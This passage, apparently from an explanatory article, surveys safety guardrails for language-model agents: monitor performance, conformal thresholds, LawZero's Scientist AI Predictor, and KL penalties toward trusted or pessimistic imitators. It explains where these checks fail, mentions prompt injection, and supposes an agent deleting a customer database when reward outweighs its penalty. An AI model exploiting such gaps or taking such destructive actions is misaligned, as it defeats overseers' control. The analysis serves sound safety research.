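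In household tasks, warning the agent and asking it to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as without the monitor. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but it completed fewer tasks than with warnings. In driving tasks, the monitor warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds in the household tasks and about 100 in the driving tasks. The monitor is hundreds of times faster than ShieldAgent, probably because it does a lookup in a small model instead of querying a large one.

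A more flexible option is to use a learned world model, possibly another language model, to predict what an action will lead to. But *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving such predictions a larger role in the agent's decisions didn't steadily improve safety. So it seems wise to measure how the agent behaves with the guardrail, as well as how accurate the guardrail's predictions are.

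### Giving a checker a stated error rate

A checker's error rate on a test set is only an estimate. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, turns test results into a guarantee without requiring the checker to be accurate. *SafePath* (2025) uses it to choose safe paths for vehicles that a language model helps navigate. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) uses an extension called conformal risk control, which can limit the average of any bounded loss, such as the rate of safety violations.

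For a guardrail, it could work as follows. The checker gives each proposed action a risk score and blocks actions above a threshold. The designer collects n cases in which people have judged whether the action was harmful, and chooses the most permissive threshold for which

(harmful actions that would pass + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The probability that the next case is a harmful action that passes is then at most α. With 199 cases and α = 0.05, up to nine harmful actions may pass, since (9 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.05. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next case as if it were a failure. The guarantee holds even with a poor checker, but the designer will have to choose a very strict threshold.

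The guarantee requires the old cases and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It also limits failures as a share of all cases, most of which may be harmless. To limit the share of harmful actions that the checker misses, the designer has to use only harmful cases.

The delivery example shows how lenient this guarantee can be. The log has twenty uses and no harm, so the formula gives 1/21, or 4.8%, and route B passes if the designer's limit is 5%. The exact one-sided limit needed 45 harmless uses at 90% confidence. The conformal limit holds on average over all the logs the designer might have collected. If p is 0.14, only about 5% of such logs contain no harm, so the rule usually blocks the route and the average risk stays under 1%. But a designer who has one of those harmless logs will send the agent down a route with a 14% risk.

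*C-SafeGen* (2026) applies conformal methods to text. A guardrail model checks each claim as the language model produces it and flags the claim if its score is above a threshold. The paper proves a bound on the risk for given settings and gives a range of settings proven to achieve a desired level of risk.

Exchangeability is harder to defend for an agent, because each step depends on earlier ones and the guardrail's interventions change what happens next. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty for a system that decides at each step whether a small language model should hand the work to a larger one. The system's confidence estimates are calibrated only on average, which the paper notes doesn't bound the probability of a wrong decision in any particular case. A designer could instead treat each complete run as one case. The runs should be exchangeable if the tasks come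 from the same source and the agent stays the same, but people would then have to judge 199 full runs to get 199 cases.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) avoids assumptions about the data by using conformal decision theory. The method makes the guardrail stricter after a loss and slightly more permissive after a success, which keeps the average loss close to a target in the long run. The Lagrange multiplier uses similar feedback and has a similar drawback. The guardrail becomes stricter after it has let harm through, so the method can't protect against an accident that must not happen even once.

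### Scientist AI as a guardrail

The harm bound requires the probability that an action causes harm, where "harm" is described in ordinary language. Bengio considers it impractical to have people label enough situations to define such a description. He instead proposes a system that learns to translate the words into formal variables and assigns a probability to each possible interpretation.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop a system of this kind, called Scientist AI. The original plan was to run it alongside an AI agent as a guardrail, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025).

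*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper with the guardrail based on log-odds, describes the design in more detail. The design's main part is the Predictor, a model that estimates how likely any statement is to be true given other statements. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X". Suppose the delivery agent tries to send its customer list to a contractor because an email says the contractor is authorised. The Predictor should treat the email as evidence that someone made this claim, and separately estimate how likely the claim is to be true. Another component, the Explainer, suggests facts that may bear on the answer, and the Predictor averages over them.

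The Predictor must also have no incentive to influence events. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people gives it an incentive to choose answers for their effects. The Predictor's training therefore never rewards an answer for what happens after someone uses it.

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that raises the risk of harm too much despite the guardrail:

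P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C · R

The paper groups the Predictors that random initialisation could produce by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, and the strength of the bound depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. R should be small because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, and few Predictors give such answers by chance. C should be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure either number.

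The theorem also leaves out much of what a guardrail for today's agents would have to handle, including errors caused by too little data or computing power and *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the agent reads. It doesn't cover the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor either. The theorem measures safety against the Bayesian posterior instead of the true probabilities, so in the delivery example a perfect Predictor would give the posterior average for route B, which is too low if p is 0.05.

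The guardrail also relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is the safe option, but stopping may be the most dangerous option for an agent halfway through changing a database. According to the paper, such uses therefore need a cautious default action.

Most of this is still a plan. The paper gives only a list of requirements for preparing the training data, and doesn't test whether current training methods can meet its conditions. LawZero has published experiments showing that language models can detect and locate disturbances to their internal activity, but these address a different question. On its research page, LawZero says it expects Scientist AI to provide a guardrail, but gives no further detail. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a tool that developers could attach to existing models.

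The Canadian and German governments committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero in September 2026, partly for computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. But LawZero doesn't appear to have published how often a Scientist AI guardrail raises false alarms or misses harms, or how much delay it adds, so nobody can yet compare it with ShieldAgent or ProbGuard on these measures.

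LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. This may be right for the Predictor, since a more accurate estimate should reduce both false alarms and missed harms. The designer still has to choose a threshold, which trades one kind of error against the other.

### Staying close to a trusted model

With 10⁹⁴ possible commands, SPIBB would copy the baseline almost everywhere. Developers of language models therefore commonly let the new model differ from a trusted one but charge it for doing so. They train it to maximize

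expected reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π is the new model, π₀ is the trusted one, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and β sets the size of the penalty. Safe RLHF includes such a penalty alongside its cost constraint.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains what this does. The best model under the penalty is the trusted model with each output x reweighted by its reward r(x):

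π(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the trusted model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose the trusted model chooses route B for 1% of deliveries, and route B has a reward 1 higher than route A. With β = 1, the new model chooses route B 2.7% of the time. This rises to 60% with β = 0.2 and 99.6% with β = 0.1.

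This formula guarantees that, if rewards differ by at most 1, no output can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the trusted model. This factor is 2.7 for β = 1 but about 22,000 for β = 0.1. The guarantee holds only for the exact optimum, which real training approximates.

A developer can instead measure the divergence, but a small value per token is misleading for long texts because it adds up. A divergence of 0.04 per token reaches 20 over 500 tokens, which is enough for the new model to produce, every time, something the trusted model would write once in 485 million attempts.

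The trusted model is another weak point. Ideally it would be a person or group whose behaviour is safe, but in practice it is a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that the penalty can fail with such an imitator, even an ideal Bayesian one. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator's training data don't determine what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take.

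Suppose the imitator assigns a posterior of 0.99 to the theory that a dispatcher would never delete the customer database, and 0.01 to the theory that the dispatcher would do so half the time. The imitator then gives deletion a probability of 0.005. If the first theory is true, a penalty based on the dispatcher's actual behaviour would be infinite for an agent that deletes the database. The penalty based on the imitator is 5.3 times β, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

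To fix this, the paper uses the pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues as the trusted model, and sums up the new rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible theory gives it. In the example, deletion gets a probability of 0, so the penalty is infinite again. If the true theory is in the plausible set, a model's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a model that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the person.

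This guarantee is much stronger than that of an ordinary penalty, but the theories may disagree so much that the pessimistic imitator gives almost every action a probability near 0. No model can then stay close to it, and the agent has to ask a person what to do. According to the paper, a continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback. An ordinary language model also keeps no explicit list of theories and gives only one probability for each token, so there is no set of probabilities from which to take the lowest. A developer could train several imitators and use the lowest probability that any of them gives, but the theorem wouldn't apply unless one of them were an accurate model of the person.
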